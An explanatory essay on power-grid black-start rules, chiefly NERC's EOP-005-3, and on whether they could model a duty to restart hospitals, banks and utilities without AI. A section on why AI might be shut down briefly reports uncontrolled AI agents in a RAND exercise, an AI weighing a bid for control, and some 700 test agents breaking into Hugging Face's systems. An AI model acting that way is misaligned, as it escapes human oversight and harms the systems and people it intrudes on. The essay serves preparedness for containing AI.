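# Grid black-start rules as a model for restarting infrastructure without AI

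## How a grid restarts from nothing, and why a restart without AI is wanted

A black start restores all or part of a power grid after a blackout, without using outside power. Grids rarely collapse completely, but those in the north-eastern United States and Ontario did in 1965 and 2003, as did those in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. In North America, the reliability standard EOP-005 requires each transmission operator, the company that runs a transmission system, to have a restoration plan. The plan sets out which generators start first, which lines carry their power and the order in which loads come back. It must be approved by a reliability coordinator, a body that oversees several transmission operators.

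The idea may have a use outside electricity. Hospitals, banks, water companies and the grids themselves increasingly run on software that includes AI, and a government might one day have to order much of that AI switched off. A law could require operators to show that their services can restart and keep running without it. This AI-off restart duty is hypothetical. It would apply to an AI-off state, in which a stated class of AI systems is not running and nothing in use depends on it. Whether the grid's rules are a good model for the duty depends partly on what a black start physically involves.

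### Why power plants need power

Most large power stations cannot start on their own. A coal, gas or nuclear plant relies on pumps for lubricating oil, fuel, feedwater and cooling water, as well as blowers, compressors and control panels, and nearly all of this equipment needs electricity before the plant produces any. Practical Engineering's video *What Is A Black Start Of The Power Grid?* puts a plant's own consumption at around 5 to 10 percent of what it generates.

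The generator also needs current. Its rotor carries a coil of copper wire instead of a permanent magnet, and the coil produces a magnetic field only when current flows through it. Without this current, called excitation, the generator produces no electricity however fast the turbine turns it. Engineers accept this drawback because they can adjust the excitation to regulate the plant's voltage. More current in the rotor gives a higher voltage at the terminals.

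A power plant normally draws the electricity it needs to start from the grid. After a total blackout, this creates a circular dependency, a loop in which each system needs another in the loop before it can start. This happened on 9 November 1965 to New York's Ravenswood station, a 1,000-megawatt plant only a few months old. It tripped because the grid's collapse had left it with no load to serve. According to T&D World's *Grateful Not Dead*, the only backup supply for its auxiliary equipment was a line to a feeder in Queens, which was also dead.

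Every plant could restart itself if it had enough standby generation, but that would be expensive. Practical Engineering calculates that 5 percent of one station's output, with the station at only a quarter of capacity, is 18 megawatts, which would take more than a hundred ordinary standby generators. Companies therefore designate a small number of black-start units. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the standards, calls such a unit a "Blackstart Resource". Its definition, as Power Magazine reports it, requires the unit to start without support from the grid and to be able to stay energized with no connection to it. A plant that started alone but tripped for lack of load, as Ravenswood did, would not meet the second requirement.

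### From the first unit to a joined grid

Operators begin by opening circuit breakers to divide the dead network into sections, so that the first few megawatts do not have to supply a whole city. They also look for damage along the lines they plan to use. Cummings (2021), a consultant with 45 years in the industry, includes both tasks in a briefing on black starts. Engineers call the first task "sectionalization", and *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) lists it as the first of four phases, followed by generator recovery, load recovery and synchronization.

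The black-start unit then starts itself. It is often a combustion turbine or a hydroelectric plant, which needs only a little electricity to open its gates and excite its generators. In the sequence the US Department of Energy (2019) describes, a small on-site source, such as a diesel generator, first powers the controls, the safety and communication systems, the cooling and the fuel handling. Staff then configure the plant's internal circuits for start-up and bring the turbine to speed. Once the plant is generating, it energizes its own transformers and the transmission lines connected to them.

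System operators next switch the network so that a single route, called the cranking path, carries power from the black-start unit through lines and substations to another generator. Substations along the path disconnect their transformers so that the towns they serve don't use up the power. The second generator, called the "next-start" unit, uses this power to run its pumps and fans, starts, and adds its own much larger output. In 1965, a 12-megawatt gas generator in Southampton, New York, supplied enough power to restart plants on Long Island, and those plants restored power to New York City.

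Operators start reconnecting customers well before all the generators are back, partly because the grid itself needs the load. A large steam unit runs badly at close to zero output, and the voltage rises on a long line with almost nothing connected to it. Connecting some load fixes both problems. *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* therefore calls for the plan to cover the load "needed to stabilize generation and frequency", and Cummings would add power electronics and batteries along the path to hold the voltage steady.

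Too much load at once is just as dangerous. Generation has to match demand at every moment. When operators connect a new block of customers, the extra energy first comes from the generators' spinning rotors. The rotors slow down, and the frequency of the whole system falls until the turbines receive more water or fuel. The lowest point is called the nadir. A continental grid has so much spinning mass that adding one more town makes no visible difference, but on a system of two or three generators, the same town can lower the frequency enough for protective devices to disconnect the plants, and the restart has to begin again. Operators commonly keep each block below 5 percent of the generating capacity online at the time, a rule of thumb that *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* weighs against the pressure to restore power quickly.

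That ceiling is tighter than it looks, because equipment that has been off for hours draws more power than usual when it comes back on. The district's refrigerators and air conditioners all start together, and their motors draw a surge of current as they speed up. Practical Engineering puts this demand at up to eight to ten times normal, easing after about half an hour. With 200 megawatts online, the rule allows a block of less than 10 megawatts, and a neighbourhood that normally uses one megawatt could take nearly all of it.

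To save time, operators usually restore several parts of the grid at once. Each part, called an island, runs on its own until operators join it to others. Before joining two islands, operators must match their voltages and frequencies and make sure their waves rise and fall together. If an operator closes the breaker at the wrong moment, each set of generators pushes against the other as if driving a motor, which can cause severe damage. *System Restoration* (2025), a course from the large US grid operator PJM, includes the conditions for joining two islands in its learning objectives, along with the effect of new load on frequency.

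The Iberian restart of 28 April 2025 shows the sequence at full scale, including failed attempts. The grid collapsed at 12:33 Spanish time. According to ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, Spain re-energised a line from France at 12:44 and its link to Morocco at 13:04, while several of its hydroelectric plants began black starts. By 15:30, Power Peak Digest reports, eight islands were running in Spain. Portugal had only its own resources at first, so only its restart began as a black start in the strict sense. Its two black-start plants failed in their early attempts and succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, each creating an island, and a line from Spain sped up the restoration from 18:36. The Portuguese transmission grid was complete at 00:22 and the Spanish one at around 04:00. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes two strategies: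 Spain relied mainly on its neighbours and added black starts, and Portugal did the reverse.

### The control room

People direct all of this from control rooms that may be hundreds of kilometres from the equipment. They monitor and control it through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from substations and power plants and sends back commands to open or close breakers. Investigators know from SCADA, for instance, that the voltage at one connection point in Badajoz was 434.0 kilovolts, against an upper limit of 435, at the last reading around the time solar plants there dropped off the Spanish grid.

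A second layer of software, the energy management system (EMS), estimates the state of the whole grid from thousands of SCADA readings, some of them missing or wrong. It also calculates what would happen if a given line or generator failed next. SCADA, the EMS, the controllers inside a power plant and the relays that trip a line are all operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment.

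None of these systems needs AI, and control rooms had them long before machine learning worked well. But *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes power and water operators adopting AI for forecasting, anomaly detection and cyber-defence. It focuses less on the equipment than on the risk that people will lose the ability to run it without AI.

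### Why anyone would want a restart without AI

Infrastructure may have to restart without AI if AI systems are deliberately shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need the capacity to shut dangerous systems down fast, and treats doing so as fairly simple if the systems are in known data centres. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, examines general-purpose AI that human oversight fails to constrain. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and it recommends that AI developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them. Its main recommendations deal with detecting the danger and containing it, which leaves the further problem of what happens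 to a hospital or a waterworks during the containment.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses to a runaway system into three classes. Class 0 stays within a single facility. Class 1 affects shared infrastructure, by closing groups of data centres or cutting networks. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity, and Gruetzemacher expects it to harm perhaps billions of people through the loss of medicine, food and water. Even Class 1 could be ruinous, since a few days without digital systems might break supply chains that can no longer run without them.

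The proposed answer is "resilience to containment measures", which means preparation that makes the emergency response itself survivable. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, pharmaceutical supply and backup for the power system. Besides reducing suffering, such preparation would make leaders more likely to order a shutdown when they should, because they would expect the harm to be manageable. Gruetzemacher also suggests that the damage that justifies a measure should be roughly as great as the damage the measure would do. If so, a less destructive shutdown would be justified sooner. Preparation is also claimed to make the threat of shutdown credible to an AI system weighing a bid for control, which could otherwise dismiss it as a bluff.

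Gruetzemacher argues for the claim about leaders but offers no data. The nearest evidence comes from four role-playing exercises at RAND, which *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes. Fifty participants, seven of them current or former senior US government principals, played the president's national security advisers during a vast cyberattack that turned out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. In every run, they wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the United States could manage a wide shutdown. They expected serious side effects from emergency measures but could not say how serious. They did not refuse to act for fear of the consequences, which would have been the clearest support for Gruetzemacher, but many wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, which the argument says leaders would need. The exercises were two-hour games,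 so they cannot show what a real president would do.

Two events in 2026 make the scenario easier to picture. On 12 June the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore full access until 1 July. The episode shows that a stop can affect many more people than the order covers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) also uses it to show how little law governs stopping AI. One of the models had been public for just three days, so few essential services can have depended on it. Withdrawing a model that customers had used for two years could cause much more disruption. In July some 700 OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own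 defences, and no national shutdown was needed.

Services could also lose their AI through an ordinary fault. The LessWrong post *Idea*, which proposes "safe fallback" rules for widely deployed AI, was prompted by an incident in which GPT-4 produced nonsense and OpenAI needed seven hours to fix it. If a bank's main system and its supposedly separate backup both call the same model, one fault in that model disables both, which is called a common-cause failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of shared weakness from a cascade, in which failure spreads from one service to the next, and warns that services failing together do not prove a cascade. The distinction matters for a restart because a shared component has to be replaced everywhere, while breaking one link might stop a cascade.

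Preparing for a restart makes any shutdown less damaging, including a mistaken one, and so makes it easier to order one by mistake. Preparation doesn't help anyone judge whether a shutdown is justified. Gruetzemacher would allow the most drastic measures only with very high confidence that the threat is real and approval at the highest political level, but concedes that such confidence may not come quickly.

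Written plans would not be enough. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for firms that depend on AI, counts human oversight as a real fallback only if people staff it, keep the skill to work without the AI and practise. It calls the fallback "fictional" where a firm has let its manual process lapse. A severe emergency could demand two different abilities. After a Class 1 shutdown, the lights might stay on and people would have to carry on without AI. After a Class 2 shutdown, the grid itself would be down and engineers would face a black start in the AI-off state. They might not have the help from neighbours that Spain had, since a worldwide shutdown would affect neighbouring countries too.

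### The argument in five premises

No published proposal appears to carry EOP-005 over to AI clause by clause. Perez comes closest in substance, with a duty on hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain a defined minimum of service during an AI-related interruption: enough to triage patients, authorize payments or keep water flowing. Perez finds no such duty in existing continuity law or in the AI instruments. The forum posts reach similar ideas from the side of safety, and *Idea* anticipates part of Gruetzemacher's reasoning, in that its author expects AI developers to use remote shutdown tools more readily once safe fallbacks are standard. The argument that black-start rules could guarantee a restart without AI therefore has to be reconstructed, and it needs five premises:

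1. Black-start duties give power companies a real ability to restart a grid.
2. Regulators can define the AI-off state and check that a service has reached it.
3. Whatever people can restart in the AI-off state, they can also keep running in it.
4. Nothing works against the restart while it is under way.
5. Lawmakers can write the duty for other sectors, and those sectors can enforce it and pay for it.

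## What black-start rules require of power companies

The first premise is that black-start duties give power companies a real ability to restart a grid. The current standard, *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3*, sets out these duties in sixteen requirements. Most of them apply to transmission operators and the generator operators that run black-start units. One also applies to local distribution companies and transmission line owners if a restoration plan gives them a role.

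The legal definition of a black-start unit is looser than Power Magazine's summary suggests. A unit needs only one of the two abilities in that summary, either starting alone or staying energized without the grid. It must also be able to energize a bus, the conductor in a substation where lines and generators meet, and to supply the power, voltage control and frequency control that the restoration plan requires. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC in the United States, approved this definition in Order 749, *System Restoration Reliability Standards* (Federal Register, 2011).

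Finally, the transmission operator must have included the unit in its plan. A generator that can start on its own but is not in a plan does not meet NERC's definition of a "Blackstart Resource", so the testing requirements do not apply to it.

### The restoration plan

A transmission operator must carry out its approved restoration plan after any blackout that requires black-start units. The plan has to identify each unit by name, location, type and capacity, and each cranking path with its first switching steps. It also sets the acceptable voltage and frequency limits during the restart and contains procedures for joining restored areas to each other and to neighbouring systems. Nuclear plants cannot black-start, but they need outside power to keep their reactors cool after a shutdown, so the plan must describe how operators will supply that power and with what priority.

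The plan has to cover restoration only until operators no longer have to choose the next load by its effect on frequency and voltage and can consider, for instance, who needs power most. It does not have to cover restoring power to every customer.

Each year the transmission operator reviews the plan and submits it to the coordinator again. Between reviews, it must submit a revised plan if a permanent change to the high-voltage grid would affect its ability to carry out the current one. The revision is due before a planned change is made, or within 90 days after the operator identifies an unplanned one. NERC (2017), in its petition proposing these rules to FERC, explained that it limited this requirement to permanent changes so that companies would not have to rewrite their plans for every temporary arrangement during maintenance or construction. A line on a cranking path could therefore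 be out of service for months without the operator having to revise its plan.

The rule on revisions also concerns only the physical grid. A company that installed an AI tool in its control room would probably not have to revise its restoration plan, even if its operators came to rely on the tool during a restart.

A company must keep a copy of the approved plan in both its main control room and its backup, in electronic form or on paper. It could therefore comply with only electronic copies, which nobody may be able to open while the computers are down.

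### Checking the plan and testing the units

At least once every five years, the transmission operator must verify that its plan would work. It must confirm that the black-start units can energize the cranking paths and pick up the first loads. This takes both real power, which runs equipment, and reactive power, which supports the voltage. The operator must also establish the location and size of the stabilizing loads, and whether the available generators can keep voltage and frequency within limits.

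A transmission operator can verify its restart plan by analysing actual events, by testing or by simulation, so it can check the entire plan on a computer without energizing a line. A steady-state simulation calculates the voltages and flows after a switching step has settled, while a dynamic simulation follows what happens in the seconds after the switch closes. Some companies had read the previous version of the standard as requiring both kinds for every step of the restart. NERC reworded it to make clear that a combination of the two for the whole process is enough.

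Tests of black-start units must involve running them. The transmission operator sets the content and length of the tests, within minimum rules, and the generator operator carries them out. A unit must show that it can start in isolation from the grid or, if it qualifies by staying energized without a connection, that it can do so. It must also energize a bus. If that isn't possible during the test, the company may affirm that the unit is capable of it, for example by checking that the relay that closes the breaker responds. The minimum rules don't require the test to continue down the cranking path to the next generator.

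Each unit must be tested at least once every three calendar years. If this means that every run of three consecutive calendar years must contain a test, a unit tested in January 2024 would not need another test until December 2027, almost four years later. The generator operator records the date, the duration, the time the unit took to start and any test requirement the unit failed to meet. It must provide the results within 30 days of a request from the transmission operator or the coordinator.

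Between tests, the transmission operator relies on generator operators to report problems. A generator operator has 24 hours to report any known change that affects a unit's ability to perform its role in the plan. This requirement is much stricter than the 90-day rule for the grid, and it covers temporary as well as permanent faults. It cannot cover a fault that nobody has noticed, such as a dead battery in a starting system unused since the last test.

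### Training, drills and agreements

Control-room operators must receive restoration training every year. The training covers the restoration plan, restoration priorities, building cranking paths, joining re-energized sections, and returning to normal balancing of supply and demand. The standard sets no minimum number of training hours for these operators.

Power companies must give at least two hours of training every two calendar years to staff who start the black-start units and to field switching staff whose tasks in the plan fall outside their normal duties. That minimum provides little practice for such delicate work.

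The rule for field staff was controversial because it applies to people who perform "unique tasks". During the consultation on Order 749, the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Pacific Northwest, wanted the phrase defined because it was unsure what it meant. NERC replied that the words had their ordinary meaning and gave the example of operating a synchroscope, the instrument that shows whether two live sections of grid are in step. According to the Federal Register, FERC accepted this answer because companies restore their systems in such different ways that a more precise term would not fit them all. The current rule adds only that the tasks must be outside a person's normal ones.

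Transmission operators and generator operators must also take part in restoration drills when their reliability coordinator requests it. Simulations count as drills.

Every transmission operator must agree on a written contract or procedure with each generator operator that runs a black-start unit for it, and the document must refer to the testing requirements. The generator operator must have written instructions for starting the unit and energizing a bus.

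### What the reliability coordinator does

A blackout can affect several transmission operators, whose restoration plans might conflict if, for instance, two of them count on the same line. A companion standard, NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3*, makes the reliability coordinator responsible for preventing such conflicts. The coordinator has 30 days to approve or reject an operator's plan, with reasons. It must also read neighbouring coordinators' restoration plans within 60 days of receiving them, and the coordinators have 30 days from written notice to resolve any conflict.

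The coordinator has its own plan for the whole area and reviews it at least every 13 months. The plan applies until all the area's transmission operators are connected to each other and the area is connected to all its neighbours. According to NERC, the coordinator takes operational authority during a restart and assigns tasks, then gradually hands operations back. It holds two restoration drills a year and must invite each transmission operator and generator operator named in the plans at least once every two calendar years.

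Before approving a transmission operator's plan, the coordinator has to determine whether it is compatible with the coordinator's own plan and with those of the other transmission operators in its area. The transmission operator, not the coordinator, has to verify that the plan would restart the grid, through the check it does every five years. FERC considered requiring coordinators to verify their own plans too, but accepted the industry's argument that this would duplicate the companies' checks and the drills.

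The standard also sets no criteria for rejecting a plan. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States, objected that a company might learn why its plan was rejected without learning what would get it approved. It asked for formal criteria, and for a plan to count as approved if the coordinator did not act within the 30 days. FERC declined both requests. It expected the reasons for a rejection to rest on engineering principles that any transmission operator would understand, and it said automatic approval could bypass the coordinator's authority. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association, pointed out that the earlier plan would remain in force if the coordinator rejected a revision.

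This division of labour would be harder to copy in a duty to restart without AI, because a hospital, its water supplier and its bank have no common coordinator to check whether their plans depend on one another.

### How the rules came about

The first version of NERC's restoration rule, *System Restoration Plans* (2005), took effect in April 2005, less than two years after the north-eastern blackout of 2003. It required a plan for restoring the system in a "stable and orderly manner" after a partial or total shutdown. Later that year, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which gave FERC the power to approve and enforce reliability standards and to certify an organization to write them. FERC certified NERC in 2006 and approved 83 of its 107 submitted standards in 2007, including one on restoration plans. It also told NERC to add time frames for training and for reviewing the plans.

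FERC did not rule on a separate standard for regional black-start plans, partly because that standard referred to regional criteria that nobody had submitted. FERC called such standards "fill-in-the-blank" standards. Version 2 of EOP-005, which FERC approved in Order 749, replaced the regional approach with uniform national duties. NERC had asked for approval at the end of 2009, and companies had two years to prepare after FERC granted it, so the new duties did not apply until 2013.

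Version 2 also dropped a requirement that companies test the telecommunications equipment they would need in a restart. FERC wanted to restore the requirement and thought that testing only during annual drills was too infrequent. Every company and association that commented on the point objected that another standard, COM-001, already required such tests. FERC replied that COM-001 did not cover generator operators or distribution companies, but it left NERC to close that gap in COM-001. EOP-005-3 still does not require telecommunications tests.

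FERC's *Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018) approved version 3 of the restoration standard ten months after NERC's petition. The most important change is that transmission operators must now "develop and implement" a restoration plan, where before they had to "have" one. NERC removed a separate requirement to use the plan after a blackout because the new wording covered it. The removed requirement had also allowed operators to depart from a plan that was not working. NERC assured FERC that they could still do so, as long as the strategies in the plan provide for it.

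In Canada, British Columbia made the same text, NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, mandatory in October 2020, and the province's utilities commission enforces it. Alberta's system operator, AESO, has its own version, also titled *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (2023).

No successor to version 3 appears to be planned. None of the projects in the draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) would revise EOP-005 or EOP-006. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a briefing from the body that enforces the standards in Texas, lists the new standards due to take effect by 2029, and EOP-005 is not among them. NERC expects AI tools to be one of its main subjects over the next three years, along with cloud services and computational loads (data centres and similar users of power), but its projects on those subjects do not cover restoration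 plans.

Writing a new standard is usually slow, partly because the industry votes on each draft. About four in five first ballots fail. But FERC can speed up the process. Coyne reports that in July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to submit standards for computational loads by the end of the year.

### Audits, penalties and payment

NERC and its regional bodies audit companies and can enforce the standards under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce them itself. Each requirement has a risk rating based on how much a violation could endanger the grid. Developing and implementing a restoration plan is rated high, keeping a copy in both control rooms is rated low, and almost all the other requirements are rated medium.

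A second rating describes how far a company fell short. A transmission operator commits a lower-severity violation if its approved plan lacks one of the required elements, and a severe violation if it has no approved plan or does not carry out the plan when it should. For a reliability coordinator, holding one drill in a year instead of two is a moderate violation and holding none is a severe one.

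Companies demonstrate compliance mainly through documents, showing auditors dated plans, training materials, test records and receipts for the notices they sent. They generally keep these for three years or back to the last audit, depending on the requirement. Auditors can use the records to confirm that a unit started on a certain day or that staff attended a two-hour course, but can judge much less from them about how well those people would restore a dead grid. The severity ratings do not depend on that ability.

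In 2010 FERC proposed that NERC collect data on how companies performed in restoration drills, so that others could learn from them. NERC doubted that the benefit would justify the effort, since companies already held a formal debriefing after each drill. The Bonneville Power Administration worried that sensitive information could reach people who would misuse it. FERC still saw a benefit, because the lessons from a debriefing do not necessarily reach everyone who could use them. But it decided to let the industry gain experience with the new standards first. Version 3 requires proof that the drills took place, but does not require a report on how they went.

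EOP-005-3 neither sets a price for black-start service nor requires any generator to offer it. Companies set payment in their agreements or, in regions with an organized electricity market, follow the grid operator's tariff, which generally passes the cost on to users of the transmission network.

The administrative cost is small. For the previous version of the two restoration standards, FERC counted 26 reliability coordinators, 176 transmission operators, 230 generator operators with testing duties, and 678 transmission owners and distribution companies with staff to train. It estimated that each generator operator's testing duty took 80 hours of engineers' time a year, worth $5,143. Its estimates add up to about $3 million a year for all these companies, and it expected the burden on each company to stay the same under version 3. But these figures cover only reporting and record-keeping.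 Building, fuelling and maintaining black-start units costs extra, and a sector that had to create manual backups for AI from nothing would also face equivalent costs.

### What the standard leaves out

EOP-005-3 sets deadlines for paperwork but not for restoring power. A transmission operator that took a week to reconnect its customers could still comply if it had an approved plan and followed it. The practical reason for having no restoration deadline is that the time needed depends on what caused the blackout and what it damaged, which a company cannot know in advance. Without a deadline, however, the standard gives the public no minimum level of service to expect.

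Operators must train and take part in drills, but the standard does not require any drill to simulate a failure of control computers, such as SCADA or the energy management system. Other standards cover such failures. EOP-008-2 requires a plan for running the grid after the loss of the main control centre, and EOP-004-4 requires a company to report a complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre if it lasts 30 minutes or more. Neither requires anyone to practise a black start under those conditions, although staff from FERC and NERC have studied how companies would manage one.

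EOP-005-3 does not mention AI, so a company may use whatever software it likes to plan or guide a restart. A company could also make AI essential to its restart without breaking any of the standard's sixteen requirements. For example, an operator might use a model to choose which block of customers to connect next and pass its audit with the same plan, test records and training certificates as before. A rule that companies must be able to restart without AI would therefore need to make them identify the software their restart depends on, which EOP-005-3 does not require.

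### Restoration times in Great Britain and the European rules

In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that operates the electricity system, is legally required to be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours of a nationwide blackout, and all demand within five days, according to its *Electricity System Restoration Standard*. NESO has until 31 December 2026 to put the necessary arrangements in place.

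The 60 percent target applies to each of Great Britain's seven restoration regions, which makes it stricter than a single national target, which NESO could meet while one region remained completely dark. One NESO document also makes the target stricter by defining the percentages as shares of peak national demand, which is more than the country uses at most times. For comparison, Spain and Portugal each rebuilt their transmission grids within 16 hours in 2025, with their neighbours' help.

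The UK government imposed the standard through a direction in October 2021. NESO's *GC0156* records the changes that put it into effect in the Grid Code, the technical rules for companies that use the network. The government's policy paper on the standard reported that generators and consumer groups supported the idea as long as it put no company at a commercial disadvantage. Every year NESO publishes an account of its preparations and, according to its *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2024), submits it to the energy regulator, Ofgem, for review. The *Assurance Framework 2026–27* states that NESO will meet the deadline with the industry's cooperation.

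That is a forecast by the organization that has to meet the target, and only a national blackout could fully test it. The government's wording allows for this by requiring NESO to have "sufficient capability and arrangements in place". In ordinary times, Ofgem therefore has to rely on plans, models and partial tests, much as an American auditor would, to judge whether NESO could meet the target. The deadline still gives everyone a figure to plan towards, which EOP-005-3 does not. Engineers can use it to calculate how many black-start units a region needs to recover 60 percent of its demand in a day.

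The European Union's rules are closer to the North American ones. Regulation 2017/2196, the network code on emergency and restoration, requires transmission operators to have restoration plans and requires black-start generators to be tested at least every three years. It sets no deadline for restoring power to customers. It goes further than EOP-005-3 on communications by requiring the companies involved in a restart to have voice systems that work for at least 24 hours without outside power.

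Great Britain still has a restoration plan based on the European code. NESO (2025) lists the plan's editions, including one from March 2024 that incorporated the new restoration standard. The British deadline therefore supplements a system of plans and tests, and North American regulators could add a deadline without abandoning their own plans and tests.

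## Units that can start alone, and what they still depend on

NERC's definition of a black-start unit covers the loss of only one input, power from the grid. A gas turbine with a diesel starter engine can meet the definition and still fail in a blackout if it lacks gas, a telephone line to the control room, or a connection to an AI system its staff rely on.

A claim that a unit is "able to start alone" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which inputs are missing and for how long. A complete claim might be that a unit can start, and then supply its planned output for 72 hours, with no grid power, no new fuel and no public telephone service. A duty to restart without AI would add a stated class of AI systems to the missing inputs. The claim should also cover losing all the inputs at the same time, because a unit may cope with losing either of two inputs but not both.

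*Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (FERC and NERC, 2023), a study of nine electricity and gas companies, describes two units in Texas that still need outside power or fuel to start. One needs power from a utility but can draw it from a neighbouring grid. The basic test in Texas accepts this, so the unit counts as black-start even though it could not start if both grids were blacked out. The other unit can run on oil if its gas is cut off, but it has to start on gas before it can switch. The start takes less than five minutes and uses very little gas, but the unit cannot start if the pipeline is empty, even with oil in its tank.

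### Gas that needs electricity

Natural gas travels from wells to a power station through processing plants that clean it and pipelines whose compressors keep it moving. Much of this equipment runs on electricity from the grid. Gas production and processing in Texas depend heavily on grid power, and some gas companies told FERC and NERC that only a limited number of their facilities had backup power. This creates a circular dependency, because the black-start unit needs gas from equipment that needs electricity from the unit.

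Some gas pipelines depend on grid electricity more than others. Many compressors burn gas from the pipeline they serve. For *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), NERC surveyed companies on the two large power networks that cover most of the United States outside Texas. One pipeline company reported that 97 percent of its main compressor stations run on pipeline gas and have backup generators, while another said that some stations need electric power. A blackout might leave more gas for power stations, since most home furnaces stop when their fans and controls lose electricity. NERC accepts that this could happen but considers the amount too uncertain to rely on.

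Several companies in the survey said that the industry generally assumes gas will keep flowing in the first stages of a restart. NERC had done no analysis to support this assumption and found none by anyone else, though it may well be right. The Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had used simulations to confirm that it had enough black-start units. According to a footnote in the Texas study, those simulations assumed an uninterrupted gas supply, so they could not show whether the units would have fuel.

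A company can reduce the risk with a "firm" contract, which gives it priority over customers whose supply the pipeline may interrupt. Of the 79 companies that answered NERC's question, 42 percent lacked firm contracts for supply, transport or both. Even a firm contract may be hard to use in a blackout, because customers book their gas through computer platforms that may be down. Some Texas companies pay extra for a service that lets them take gas without booking it.

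Texas also has rules about who gets gas first in a shortage. Since April 2022, they have given households priority over all power stations, including black-start units. This protects heating during a freeze, but if a black-start unit loses its gas and stops, the same households may wait longer for the electricity their furnaces need. FERC and NERC recommended that the authorities consider giving black-start and next-start units higher priority.

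Restoring the gas system also requires gas and electricity companies to talk to each other. Most black-start plants in NERC's survey reached their fuel suppliers by landline, email or web services, and only one reported a satellite backup. In Texas, many companies did not know whom to call in the other industry in an emergency. Gas companies can ask electricity companies to treat their facilities as priority loads. After the storm of February 2021, one transmission company's list of priority loads grew from about 200 to more than 2,000, which is too long to be much help to an operator deciding which substation to energize in the first hour.

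### Fuel on the site

The simplest way out of the gas loop is to keep another fuel at the plant. About half the black-start units in NERC's survey could use a second fuel, often oil. But only three of the 11 reliability coordinators had criteria for how much backup fuel must be available and how long a unit must be able to run on it. Those three required running times of 12 to 16 hours. Most coordinators simply monitored fuel levels through surveys.

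Those hours look short compared with Spain's restart in 2025, which took more than 15 hours. ERCOT planned to require 72 hours of fuel at full output in the purchasing round that began in 2024, though it could exempt a unit if too few qualified. One Texas company needed between 7 and 20 days to replace the oil in its tanks, and several companies said their units burned oil faster than trucks could deliver it.

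A dual-fuel unit that has oil may still be unable to start on it. Most companies with dual-fuel units ran their black-start tests on the main fuel, and only a few told NERC that they had tried a start on the alternative. Some turbines also need purified water to keep emissions within permit limits, and the water system can freeze. Most companies had not looked into how a blackout would affect their oil supplier.

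### Two winter storms

During Winter Storm Uri, on 15 February 2021, the frequency of the Texas grid stayed below 59.4 hertz for over four minutes. The grid normally runs at 60 hertz, and generators may disconnect themselves if the frequency stays at or below 59.4 hertz for more than nine minutes. NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* concludes that the grid was within minutes of a much more serious failure, possibly a complete blackout.

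ERCOT had 28 black-start units, including alternates, and all of them used gas as their main fuel. At about 1:45 a.m., when the risk was greatest, four were out of service and two could run only at reduced output, which removed 14 percent of the black-start capacity. The rest was available, but a restart would have had to continue through days of extreme cold.

Over the whole storm, 82 percent of the units had an outage, a reduction in output or a failed start, though not necessarily at the same time. The fleet depended on a single main fuel, and NERC's percentages work out to 11 units with fuel problems and five with frozen equipment, including three with both.

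Winter Storm Elliott covered roughly the eastern two-thirds of the country in December 2022. According to the joint FERC and NERC report *Inquiry into Bulk Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott*, more than 150 black-start units had outages during the storm, and 119 of them burned gas. The units had a total capacity of 19,000 megawatts, but the figures cover six days and a huge area, so the full amount may not have been out at any one time. Calculating a failure rate would also require the total number of black-start units in the area.

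The storm hit the fuel supply and the power stations at the same time. Gas production fell by 16 percent in the 48 contiguous states between 21 and 24 December, and by 23 to 54 percent in the Marcellus and Utica shale fields. Ice blocked wells, and bad roads kept repair crews away. Among all types of generating unit, more than three-quarters of the failures from freezing happened above the units' documented minimum operating temperatures, when a planner relying on those documents would have expected them to run.

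In the area PJM runs, 70.5 percent of units that had not operated in the previous four weeks suffered an outage, compared with 45.5 percent of those that had. This is a warning for black-start units that run only for tests and on days of very high demand. It doesn't prove that standing idle caused the failures, since units that seldom run may also be older.

Neither storm ended in a total blackout, so no one had to rely on the surviving units to restart a grid. The storms are good evidence that severe cold can disable many black-start units in the same week. They are much weaker evidence about a blackout in mild weather, such as the Iberian one in April 2025, because pipelines and roads would probably be in better condition.

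### Several units and several paths

Utilities can reply that no sensible plan depends on one generator. A 2018 study of nine companies by FERC and NERC staff supports them. Most of the companies planned for at least two black-start units per island, though one had only a single unit per island. Another had two independent paths to its next-start generators, and units at either black-start site could energize either path. Most of the plans included units that could burn gas or oil, and most companies with gas-fired units had firm contracts for gas transport.

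When a unit retired, some companies redrew their islands or shared units with a neighbouring area. Most knew of other generators that could black-start but were not in their plans, and could call on them if a chosen unit failed. All nine companies had confirmed that they had enough units.

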